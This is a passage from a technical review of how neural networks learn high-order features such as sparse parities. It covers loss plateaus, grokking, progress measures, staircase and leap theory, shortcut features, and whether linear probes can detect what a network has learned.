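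The error depends on whether v is larger than the sum of the 99 irrelevant inputs in its block, which is typically about 10 in size. If v is smaller, the block often contributes the wrong sign, and the overall answer is wrong whenever an odd number of blocks have the wrong sign. If p is the probability that the irrelevant sum in one block is smaller than v, the error is ½ − ½p⁴. Because p is raised to the fourth power, early progress barely changes the error.

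| Relevant weights have just passed | Share of training time elapsed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 49.97% |
| 3 | 89% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 96% | 47.9% |
| 11 | 99.2% | 32% |
| 21 | 99.8% | 5% |

By the time the error falls below 49%, the relevant weights have grown fivefold and 96% of the training time is over. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time after the error leaves 49% shrinks in proportion to (n/k)^(1−k/2), so the plateau takes up nearly all of training when the blocks are large. The proof requires the product of the starting relevant weights to be positive, which holds for half of all random starts.

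The average loss in this example equals −v⁴, so it falls from −1 to −625 while the error hardly changes. A loss curve plotted from batches of 128 would not show this fall, because individual outputs have a typical size of 10,000 or more. A plateau in a measured curve means that any change is smaller than the noise.

Training does not always produce a long plateau. In the networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units that compute z^k, the error began to fall immediately, at a roughly constant rate. The error curve for the same hidden parity can therefore be flat or sloping, depending on the architecture.

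### Measuring progress during the plateau

Barak and colleagues define a *progress measure* as a quantity calculated from the current state of training that helps predict how much longer the network needs. This definition is broad enough that, for a program that tries candidate sets in a fixed order, the number already tried would qualify. A progress measure is therefore evidence against a search without memory, but it does not show that SGD relies on Fourier gaps in particular.

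Some of their measures require knowing in advance which inputs are relevant. Calculating the Fourier gap means separating the gradient entries for those inputs from the rest, and the exact version also averages over all 2ⁿ possible combinations of input values. Plotting the relevant weights requires the same knowledge. In those plots, the loss begins to fall only once the relevant weights exceed all the irrelevant ones.

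Another measure, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value, can be computed without knowing the hidden set. If a weight moved only through sampling noise, its distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, but a consistent push makes it grow faster. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, this measure rose differently on a real parity than on pure noise, even while the loss was flat.

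Someone with saved copies of the weights could therefore tell that the network was learning something without knowing what. For parity, they could also guess which input positions matter by looking at which weights moved most, because each first-layer weight belongs to one input position. Weights deeper in a large network don't correspond to single input positions, so the same measurement would reveal much less there.

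### Grokking

The runs so far used fresh examples at every step, so training error and error on new data stayed flat together. When a network reuses a small training set, the two errors can diverge, as they do in grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. For most of the delay before the network generalizes, the training loss is low and flat while test accuracy stays near chance.

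Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking on the parity of 3 bits out of 40. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 examples, using weight decay. To find which units mattered, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the transition, the predictions depended on a large share of the units. Afterwards, six units were enough in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two.

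These sizes fit known ways of computing the parity. Eight units can each detect one of the 2³ sign patterns on the relevant inputs, and a more compact version needs six. A four-unit construction also exists, but training did not produce it. The average weight size in the small group matched that of the other units until shortly before the transition, then increased rapidly while the weights of most other units shrank. If the network made progress before then, it was not visible in the overall size of the weights.

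*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer period of hidden progress in addition modulo 113. A small Transformer receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. If both numbers are random, neither alone helps predict the answer. The same task modulo 2 is XOR.

Working out what the trained network did took a good deal of manual analysis. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, at five different rotation speeds or *frequencies*. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles with the identity

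cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w is the frequency. For each possible answer c it then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. At other values of c, the waves of the five frequencies tend to cancel.

This let Nanda and colleagues measure earlier versions of the network in two ways. The *restricted loss* is computed with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it is low if the circular method already works by itself. The *excluded loss* is computed on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circular method instead of memorised answers.

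The training set held 30% of all pairs of numbers, and each training step was one full pass through it, or epoch. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the examples without using the five frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of the memorised solution, and the test loss finally dropped. The network had therefore largely learned the general method before its test performance improved.

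These measurements have the same limitation as the Fourier gap. The five frequencies differ from run to run, and Nanda and colleagues knew them only from the finished network. They also could not predict when the transition would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, says that researchers usually work out the completed mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints.

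### Why the delay occurs and when it does not end

Weight decay seems to drive the change in modular addition. The network of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and the delay was longer with less weight decay. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues explained such results in 2023 as a competition between a memorising solution and a general one, which differ in how efficiently they use the weights. Their account correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising after further training on too little data.

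*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* points to a different factor, namely that gradient descent moves much faster along some directions in weight space than along others. Throughout training on addition modulo 97, a network's gradient was far larger in its strongest direction than in its weakest. The paper's method keeps the directions but takes equally large steps along them. With this method, test accuracy rose within a few epochs, and the delay on sparse parity was also much shorter.

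This evidence is stronger than a correlation because it comes from changing the presumed cause. It suggests that slow movement along weak directions accounts for much of the delay. But the paper's mathematical analysis covers a linear classifier with one strong and one weak input, which has no high-order feature to find. Unequal speeds along different directions can therefore produce a plateau even when the solution is simple.

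Sometimes no improvement follows a plateau. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a Transformer with about 10 million parameters learned simple arithmetic. After 1.5 million training steps, it was about 98% accurate on the kinds of problem in its training data but solved none of 40 held-out problems that combined 5 and 7. A flat test curve is compatible with steady progress, but it is not by itself a reason to expect it.

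### Representation and readout

The measures for parity and modular addition are each specific to one task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses measures that require only the correct labels. It divides each network into an encoder, which turns the input into the activations of the last hidden layer, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns those activations into an answer.

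To judge the encoder, they grouped the activations by correct label and projected them onto randomly chosen subspaces. The *critical dimension* is the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear rule can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower value means the encoder separates the groups more robustly. If the network learned useful features only at the moment of grokking, the critical dimension should stay constant until then.

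Chou and colleagues tested modular addition, the composition of permutations, and the same kind of 3-bit parity among 40 inputs that Merrill and colleagues had studied. In every combination of task and architecture, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy began to rise. This early fall was roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training inputs, and 5% to 50% on test inputs.

The lower end of the second range is small, so in some networks most of the improvement on new inputs came late. Still, the parity result shows that an encoder can improve while the weight sizes of the eventual solution look ordinary. What counts as hidden progress depends partly on which quantity researchers track.

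Meanwhile, the readout was learning in a direction that favoured the training examples. Chou and colleagues measured how well the activations would guide updates of the final layer towards the correct labels, separately for training and test inputs. The gap between the two peaked at about when training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank to zero as the network grokked. It was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok. On this account, the readout fits the training data quickly, while the encoder catches up gradually.

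The same tools showed that an earlier result on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, was misleading. Researchers had produced apparent grokking by enlarging the starting weights more than fourfold and using 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The final test accuracy was about 80%, although older, simpler methods easily reach about 98%. During the plateau, the critical dimension rose and the accuracy of a linear probe fell, so the encoder was getting worse. With standard starting weights and the full data set, both the delay and the decline disappeared.

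### Hidden progress in language models

In language-model training, unlike in parity, one loss curve averages over a great many skills. The earlier experiment on a collection of parity tasks showed that sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses a method called POLCA to look for such improvements.

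POLCA works from saved checkpoints. It picks directions in weight space along which the loss curves sharply, and estimates how much the weights' movement along each one raised or lowered the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word). It then groups tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. Two skills that affect the same token can therefore appear separately, even if the token's total loss declines smoothly.

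The first test of the method used a 9-million-parameter model that added three-digit numbers. In the best POLCA group, 97% of the tokens involved carrying a 1. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves did not isolate this skill, and only 51% of the tokens in the best of those groups involved a carry. About 36% of the POLCA groups, but none of the groups from ordinary loss curves, showed a sudden improvement after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

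In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that matched grammatical patterns. One group contained cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, changed the opposite way. Of the 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

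As with parity, the loss curve here hides real changes in the weights, but for a different reason. On a hidden parity, the loss stays flat because partial progress barely lowers it. In the work of Kangaslahti and colleagues, individual improvements lower the loss, but other improvements obscure them. A carry also has low-order signal, since a large digit in a column makes a carry more likely. Both models were very small, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy calculations that may not be practical at larger scales.

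*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes a closer parallel to the parity plateau, in small Transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the models often had a partial solution but tended to repeat the same output, and their activations for different tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. The attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position draws on the others, were already moving towards the solution. Intervening directly on attention changed the length of the plateau, so slow learning of attention was at least part of the cause.

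Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and the nearly parallel activations early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released language models, so it is plausible that large models pass through similar stages. This finding does not show that a particular hidden feature was forming, because the evidence that attention improves before the loss falls comes mainly from the small models.

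*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that, later in pretraining, performance on new tasks can keep improving after the training loss has levelled off. Measurements of the models' internal states suggested that the models continued to learn structure that different training examples could share. Here too, the network kept changing while the loss stayed flat. But this general improvement is much less specific than the growth of a few known weights, and it could involve features that simple correlations would reveal just as well.

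## When does training prefer simpler features to high-order ones?

Most training tasks contain both low-order and high-order features. Gradient descent tends to learn the low-order ones first because they usually produce larger gradients at the start. Depending on how the features are related, learning a simple one can then help the network find a complex one that shares its variables, or it can remove most of the error that would have led the network to learn the complex one.

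### One variable at a time

The parity x₁x₂x₃ and the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, as target functions on n independent fair signs, depend on the same three inputs and both have degree 3. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) uses this pair to show that one function can be much harder for SGD to learn than another of the same degree.

Early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero, the push on a hidden unit's weight wᵢ is the average of the target times xᵢ times the slope of the activation function, as with a single parity. The target's x₁ term gives w₁ a constant push. Its x₁x₂ term pushes w₂ by the average of x₁ times the slope, since x₂ cancels, and that average is roughly proportional to w₁. The table gives the push that distinguishes each relevant weight from an irrelevant one, leaving out constants.

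| Weight | Target x₁x₂x₃ | Target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂w₃ | 1 |
| w₂ | w₁w₃ | w₁ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |

With 100 inputs, weights typically start at about 0.1, so the parity gives each relevant weight a push of only about 0.01. The sum gives w₁ a push of about 1, so w₁ soon becomes large. This raises the push on w₂ from about 0.1 to about 1, and as w₂ grows, the push on w₃ gets stronger too. The network finds the three variables one after another, whereas with the parity alone it has to find all three together.

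Abbe and colleagues say that a function has the *merged-staircase property* if its terms can be listed so that each adds at most one variable that earlier terms did not contain. The sum above qualifies, and so does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, because the four single-variable terms can be listed first, so the product adds no new variables. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a stricter definition from 2021, in which every term with two or more variables had to contain another term with exactly one variable fewer. That definition excludes the second example.

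The 2022 theorem concerns wide two-layer networks that see each example once and take small steps. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to n, such a network can't learn a function without the property. For instance, given x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, it learns x₁ but not x₁x₂x₃. Once it has learned x₁, w₂ grows at a rate proportional to w₃, and w₃ at a rate proportional to w₂. In the limit of many inputs both start at zero, so they stay there. In a real network they start slightly above or below zero, so they eventually grow, but more slowly.

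The property is also almost sufficient, since functions that have it can be learned with a number of examples proportional to n, apart from a few with special coefficients. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged, and training in the idealised limit preserves that symmetry. The network therefore gives x₂x₃ the same coefficient as x₁x₃, although only x₁x₃ is in the target. Changing the four coefficients at random almost always removes the problem.

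### The cost of a leap

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended the idea to functions that introduce several new variables at once. The *leap* L of a function is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3.

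The leap is at least the order, because the first term in the list must introduce all its own variables, and at most the degree. For a single parity, all three are equal. For x₁ + x₂x₃x₄x₅, the order is 1 but the leap is 4, so an inspector would detect some signal immediately even though most of the function is hard to learn.

Abbe and colleagues predict that SGD with one fresh example per step needs about n^(L−1) steps, or about n if L is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. A linear fit to fixed features needs about n to the power of the target's degree, whatever other terms the target contains. The table applies both formulas to three targets that each depend on 6 of 50 inputs.

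| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | about 310 million | about 16 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 2,500 | about 16 billion |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 50 | about 16 billion |

Adding one intermediate term to the six-bit parity reduces the predicted number of steps by a factor of 125,000. The loss curve also changes, with a plateau before each leap and a drop after it. Abbe and colleagues saw this pattern with 100 inputs and a target whose four terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. A drop in the loss followed by another plateau can therefore mean that the network has learned one term but not yet identified the variables in the next.

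The general formula is a conjecture about fully connected networks with standard random starting weights, inputs that are independent fair signs or Gaussian numbers, and targets that depend on a fixed number of those inputs. The 2022 theorem covers leap 1. For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved the formula when the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a sum of nested products in which each new term adds at least two variables. Their proof also uses a modified training procedure, in which SGD trains the first layer of a two-layer network before the second, and a correction after each step keeps the first-layer weights within bounds. Their experiments with ordinary SGD, including on five-layer networks, still show the expected plateaus.

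For fair signs, they also proved that learners that can only use noisy correlations with the label need on the order of n^L queries. This agrees with the conjecture, since each step computes a gradient for n inputs, but it does not bound SGD itself. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that proofs connecting query bounds to SGD usually assume gradient errors unlike those of ordinary SGD, and that the resulting predictions can be wrong.

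The formula also assumes that no example appears twice. Abbe and colleagues separately conjectured that reusing examples would lower the number needed only to about n^(L/2). *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) disproved this for Gaussian inputs. One of its targets was z³ − 3z, which has leap 3, where z is the input's component along a hidden direction. With 5,000 input coordinates and a batch of 15,000 examples, gradient descent partly found the direction after two steps on the same batch, while training on fresh batches learned nothing.

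After the first step, the weights carry information about the particular examples in the batch, so the second step behaves as if it were using transformed labels. This can help with a target like z³ − 3z, which does not correlate with z but whose cube does. It does not help with parity, because the label is always +1 or −1 and any transformation of it is a constant plus a multiple of the original label. Dandi and colleagues likewise found that targets with certain symmetries, such as even functions of z, stay hard to learn in any fixed number of steps.

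### A shortcut that competes with XOR

In a staircase, the simple term shares a variable with the complex term. A simple feature can instead depend on an unrelated variable that happens to predict the same label. Machine-learning researchers call this a *shortcut* or *spurious feature*, such as the grassy background in most pictures of cows.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the smallest case. The label is −x₁x₂, which is XOR with the sign reversed. A third input, x₃, equals the label on most examples and its opposite on the rest, a minority share λ. All other inputs are random. When λ is 10%, x₃ has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, while x₁ and x₂ each have none. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together on fresh batches.

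Training goes through three phases. In the very short Phase Ia, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. In Phase Ib, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar percentage rate, but x₃ also receives a constant push that is about √n times larger. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is x₃ on nearly every input.

Phase II takes up most of training. The network is now confident on the majority examples, so they contribute little to the gradient. The weight on x₃ is also so large that x₃ largely determines which units are active, and x₁ and x₂ rarely make a difference. That weight now grows more slowly, but the XOR weights grow exponentially more slowly still.

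LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 1 on majority examples and 0 on minority examples. Minority accuracy falls below chance because the network relies on x₃, which gives the wrong label on those examples. This happens with roughly as many training examples as would suffice to learn XOR if x₃ were random.

The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, with λ much smaller than 1/log n, so the minority share must shrink towards zero as inputs are added. Only the analysis of Phase II needs this assumption, which makes the minority examples too few to stop the shortcut from growing. If λ stays fixed, the network becomes more confident in x₃ than x₃'s success rate of 1 − λ justifies. The minority examples then outweigh the others in the gradient, and the weight on x₃ begins to shrink, which gives XOR a chance to grow.

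Simulations with 100 inputs agree with this account. In one run with λ at 10%, the XOR weights stayed small, but at larger λ several hidden units picked up XOR after about 500 steps. Some units then used XOR while others used x₃. Accuracy could become perfect on both groups of examples even though the shortcut remained in the weights.

A simplified calculation for a single unit suggests how long the delay could be. In it, once the shortcut has settled, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that contradict the shortcut. The rate is about 0.40 when λ is 0.1 and 0.014 when λ is 0.001, which is about 29 times slower. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer this as preliminary evidence, since the calculation ignores interactions between units and they have no full proof for a fixed λ.

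### Noisy parities in two architectures

The XOR theorem covers one architecture and a shortcut of order 1. Paren's comparison of Transformers with plain multi-layer networks (MLPs) also included noisy parities and data sets with several parities, each in its own block of the input. A larger block makes a parity harder to learn, and random label errors make it less predictive.

When a data set contained a single noisy feature, the Transformers tolerated label errors better, while the MLPs often memorised the wrong labels. The MLPs performed better on large blocks, especially with little noise and plenty of data. More data widened both differences, though the unequal sizes and training settings may again explain part of them.

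Paren then combined one perfectly predictive feature with five weak ones that each matched the label 60% of the time. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, so a network needs the strong feature to do much better. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures reached about 99.9% training accuracy, but once the strong feature's block had 10 or more bits, they usually did so by memorising the examples rather than using that feature.

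The simplest weak features did the least harm, which does not fit a general rule that simpler weak features are more damaging. When each weak feature depended on one bit, both architectures failed only at the largest strong feature, a block of 14 bits. With unlimited fresh examples, the MLPs improved, but the Transformers often did worse and sometimes learned nothing.

In an easier experiment with two features, both architectures learned to use the better one once they had at least 80,000 examples. How strongly training prefers simple features therefore depends on the amount of data, the training budget and the architecture.

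### Hidden structure without labels

The networks discussed so far learned to predict labels. Language models and many image models learn mostly from unlabelled data, where the corresponding low-order method is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which data vary most, using only covariances, which measure how pairs of measurements vary together.

In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) studied the *spiked cumulant model*, in which PCA misses part of the structure. Every data point is Gaussian noise plus a random amount *a* of one hidden direction *u* and a random amount *b* of another hidden direction *v*. A rescaling removes the extra variance along *v*, and the amounts *a* and *b* depend on each other but have zero correlation, so the covariance contains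 no information about *v*.

For example, let a be a standard Gaussian random variable, and let b be +√2 when a is more than about 0.67 away from zero and −√2 otherwise. Then a determines b completely. But b depends only on the size of a, not its sign, so positive and negative values of a cancel and the average of ab is zero. The average of a²b is not zero, because b is positive exactly when a² is large.

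Conde Mendes and colleagues define the correlation exponent k* as the smallest power k for which the average of aᵏb differs from zero. In the example, k* is 2. If k* is 1, PCA can find v. If a and b are independent, k* is infinite and finding v takes far more data. The interesting cases are finite values of 2 or more.

The learner is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It has a single hidden unit with activation function σ and uses the same weights for compression and reconstruction. If σ is linear, the best solution is the same as PCA's, which finds u and misses v, but a nonlinear unit can find both.

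Whether it does so depends on the function g(z) = σ(z)² − 2zσ(z), which determines the reconstruction loss when the length of the weight vector is fixed. Conde Mendes and colleagues expand g in Hermite polynomials, the Gaussian counterpart of parities on signs. The unit finds u quickly only if the second coefficient is negative. For it to find v as well, a non-zero third coefficient is enough if k* is 2, and a non-zero fourth coefficient is enough if k* is 3.

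| Activation function | Finds v when k* = 2 | Finds v when k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| linear | no | no |
| z² | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | can fail |
| tanh | can fail | yes |
| sigmoid, GELU | yes | yes |

"Can fail" means that for some distributions of a and b the unit finds only u. With tanh, g is symmetric around zero, so its third coefficient is zero. With ReLU, g is −z² for positive z and zero otherwise, so its third coefficient is nonzero and its fourth is zero. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, so it applies only to a smoothed version of ReLU.

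The network first learns u, which PCA can detect, and this helps it learn v, which PCA cannot detect. The unit's alignment with u starts at about 1/√n and grows exponentially. The push toward v is proportional to the square of that alignment when k* is 2, and to its cube when k* is 3.

The nonlinear autoencoder nevertheless has a higher reconstruction loss than the linear one, on both training data and new data, because no one-unit autoencoder of this kind can reconstruct better than the best linear one. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore select the linear one, which missed v. In simulations, Conde Mendes and colleagues used the learned weights to predict whether each point's coordinate along v was positive or negative. The linear autoencoder performed at chance, while suitable nonlinear ones did substantially better.

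Still, v is a single direction in the input, so an inspector with enough examples labelled by their position along v could find it with an ordinary linear probe, even on the raw data. It is hidden only from an inspector without those labels who relies on covariances. The results also cover only one hidden unit and one kind of dependence, so they show that such learning is possible, but not how common it is in large models.

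### Worked steps turn a large leap into small ones

The partly revealed solutions of Amani and colleagues lowered the order of a parity from three to two. Labels for intermediate results can also lower the order of a parity of many bits. Suppose the target is a parity of 16 bits among 32. Without intermediate labels, the network has to find the right set among about 600 million. If each training example also includes the products of pairs, then the products of those products, and so on, every step is a parity of two quantities. At the first level, the network has to choose among only 496 pairs of inputs for each product, and four levels of pairing reach the answer.

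A *chain of thought* is a series of worked steps that a model writes before its answer. Without these steps, learners that use noisy averages cannot learn large parities in polynomial time. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a version of this limit for training on a finite set of examples, assuming that small errors in the gradients are as unhelpful as possible.

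Worked steps also help when the parity covers every input bit. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning this function with worked steps than without them. The general claim that such functions require a chain of thought is still a conjecture, as the paper notes.

Once a network has learned the steps, it may no longer need to write them out. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses staged training that moves the steps into a Transformer's layers. For a parity of k bits, where k is a fixed fraction of the n inputs, the method needs log₂ k layers and log₂ k stages, each using a batch of slightly more than n² examples, up to constants. The final error is extremely small.

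### When the preference protects an inspector

Because training prefers simpler features, it is unlikely to learn a high-order one whose variables are close to independent when no lower-order term or worked step leads to it. By the formula of Abbe and colleagues, learning a leap of 6 among 1,000 inputs would take about 10¹⁵ steps, so an inspector could reasonably doubt that ordinary training had found such a feature. A simple feature that predicts almost every label also makes a high-order one less likely, because it leaves the network little error from which to learn anything else. In both cases, low-order tests are more likely to detect what the network does learn.

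The protection is much weaker when simple and complex features share variables. On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a linear fit to the inputs explains one third of the variance, and adding all pairs raises this to two thirds. The inspector would find a real signal each time and could easily stop before reaching the three-way term, even though the simple terms made that term easy to learn. Knowing only the finished task can also mislead, since a model may have learned a large parity from worked steps that its later inputs lack.

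A network that has learned a shortcut can also have learned a complex feature, as the XOR simulations show, and the shortcut may account for most of the variation in the activations. A more informative test than finding the shortcut is to run the network on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy near zero suggests that the network relies on the shortcut alone, while high accuracy means it must have learned something else. Choosing these examples requires knowing the shortcut but not the complex feature.

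## How strongly does a learned high-order feature show in the activations?

If a network's last step is linear, the layer before it always carries a linear trace of the feature that decides the output, but that trace can be weak. Even in a network with only two hidden units that computes XOR, XOR accounts for only a third of the variation in the activations.

The two hidden units from the opening section are h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, −a − b), where a and b are fair signs.

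| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 = ab | h₁ − h₂ = a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | −2 |

A linear probe on these two units recovers the XOR without error, and h₁ alone has a correlation of about 0.58 with it.

The last column shows that the two units also carry a + b, which is their difference and is uncorrelated with the XOR. The units have a total variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 lies along the direction where both rise together (the XOR) and 1 along the direction where one rises as the other falls (a + b). PCA would therefore rank a + b first and the XOR second.

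Trained networks behave similarly. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer on noisy points around the corners of a square, where opposite corners shared a label. With either ReLU or tanh units, the pattern of similarities among hidden activations matched the labels poorly. Individual units learned to distinguish the two corners within a class, much as h₁ responds to only one of the two cases where the signs match.

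### What a linear readout guarantees

Chou and colleagues split networks at the final linear layer partly because nearly all architectures have one. In a Transformer, it is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible token. If a network answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its last hidden activations, those weights are a linear probe with exactly the network's accuracy. This holds for a feature of any order, so a network that computes a 20-bit parity perfectly must make the parity linearly readable from the last hidden activations.

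If both answers are equally common, at least one unit there must also correlate with the answer. If every unit had zero correlation with the answer, every weighted sum of the units would too, and none could have the right sign on every input. But with hundreds of units, each correlation may be small.

The network's accuracy is a lower limit on what a probe can achieve. In one experiment, Chou and colleagues trained a network on data that included deliberately wrong labels. A probe on the last hidden layer predicted the correct labels better than the network did, so the activations held information that the network's readout did not fully use.

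### Where the guarantee stops

Earlier layers have no such guarantee. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small two-layer Transformers to predict a row of binary cells, where each cell's next value was the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. The training withheld direct feedback on one of the eight possible input patterns, and some of the networks worked out the missing case anyway. Linear probes at a cell's position gave these accuracies:

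| Stage | Left neighbour | Cell itself | Right neighbour | XOR of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 51.6% | 100.0% | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| After layer 1 | 75.4% | 100.0% | 75.3% | 56.8% |
| After layer 2 | 76.8% | 99.2% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The first layer brought in some information about the neighbours, but the XOR became readable only after the second layer. Disabling the first layer still cut accuracy from 100% to 20.5% in one network and to 13.1% in another. A probe for the XOR after layer 1 would have found almost nothing, even though the answer depended on that layer.

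Quantities that the network computes on the way to its answer are not covered either. If a network outputs the parity of a, b, c and d, its last layer must make abcd readable, but it need not make ab or cd readable. The network could instead count the minus signs and check whether the count is even, in which case an inspector looking for ab and cd would be looking for the wrong intermediate step.

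The guarantee is also limited to inputs on which the feature decides the output, and a probe can only learn from inputs the inspector has sampled. In the two-unit network, a probe fitted only on inputs where b = +1 relies on h₁, because h₂ is always zero there, and it classifies every example correctly. When b = −1, h₁ is always zero, and the same probe is right only half the time. Alleman and colleagues likewise found that on XOR, linear classifiers fitted under one condition transferred poorly to others.

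A probe with limited data may pick up a different feature from the one its labels describe. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses this problem, which it credits to earlier work by Marks. If v₂ is 0 on every input, v₁ is identical to the XOR of v₁ and v₂, so a probe trained to predict v₁ could learn either. Both are linearly readable in the paper's toy network, but the largest readout weight is 4 for v₁ and about 13 for the XOR. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours v₁. This helps an inspector find v₁ but doesn't help them determine whether the network also represents the XOR.

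### An easy bit and a four-bit parity

The two-unit network has only one task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network on two, one easy and one hard, to study how activations divide between features that a network has learned equally well. The network had four hidden layers and a few dozen binary inputs. One output had to report an easy bit, which was repeated across four inputs, and another had to report the parity of four other inputs. The remaining inputs were noise. After training on 4,096 examples, the network got both features right on every new example.

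Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, predicted the activations of the last hidden layer from each feature's value and measured the share of variance explained. The easy bit explained over 50% and the parity around 5%. Each feature sets one output through the same kind of linear readout, so the gap does not reflect a difference in their importance to the task. The easy bit's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the parity was improving fastest. Using a single copy of the easy bit narrowed the gap only slightly.

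Networks learn the easy bit first, for the reasons in the previous section, so learning order might explain the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the parity to convergence before introducing the easy bit, the gap narrowed, but the easy bit still dominated.

Another possible explanation is that a network can represent a parity in many ways. For example, the last hidden layer could have one unit for each of the 16 patterns of the four inputs, each active only on its own pattern. Adding the eight even-parity units and subtracting the eight odd-parity ones gives the parity exactly, but the parity explains only 1/15 of the layer's variance, or about 7%. For k bits the share is 1/(2^k − 1), which roughly halves with each added bit. The remaining variance also comes from the relevant inputs, but a measurement based on the parity alone misses it.

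Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with labels for all 16 patterns, which can capture any function of those four inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the parity first. With other hard features, the gap sometimes reversed slightly. Learning order and the variety of possible encodings together seem to account for the bias. But the corrected measurement does not make the parity itself easier to see, because the variance it adds belongs to other functions of the same inputs.

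Harder features also tended to depend on fewer units. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests whether this concentration is necessary, using a parity of 3 bits among 20. With ordinary training on about 2,000 examples, a measure of how widely units shared the computation was 0.15. A modified learning rule that spread credit more evenly among the units raised this measure to 0.96, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. So a network can compute a parity without concentrating it in a few units, although ordinary training may concentrate it.

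### Does the network use the weaker feature?

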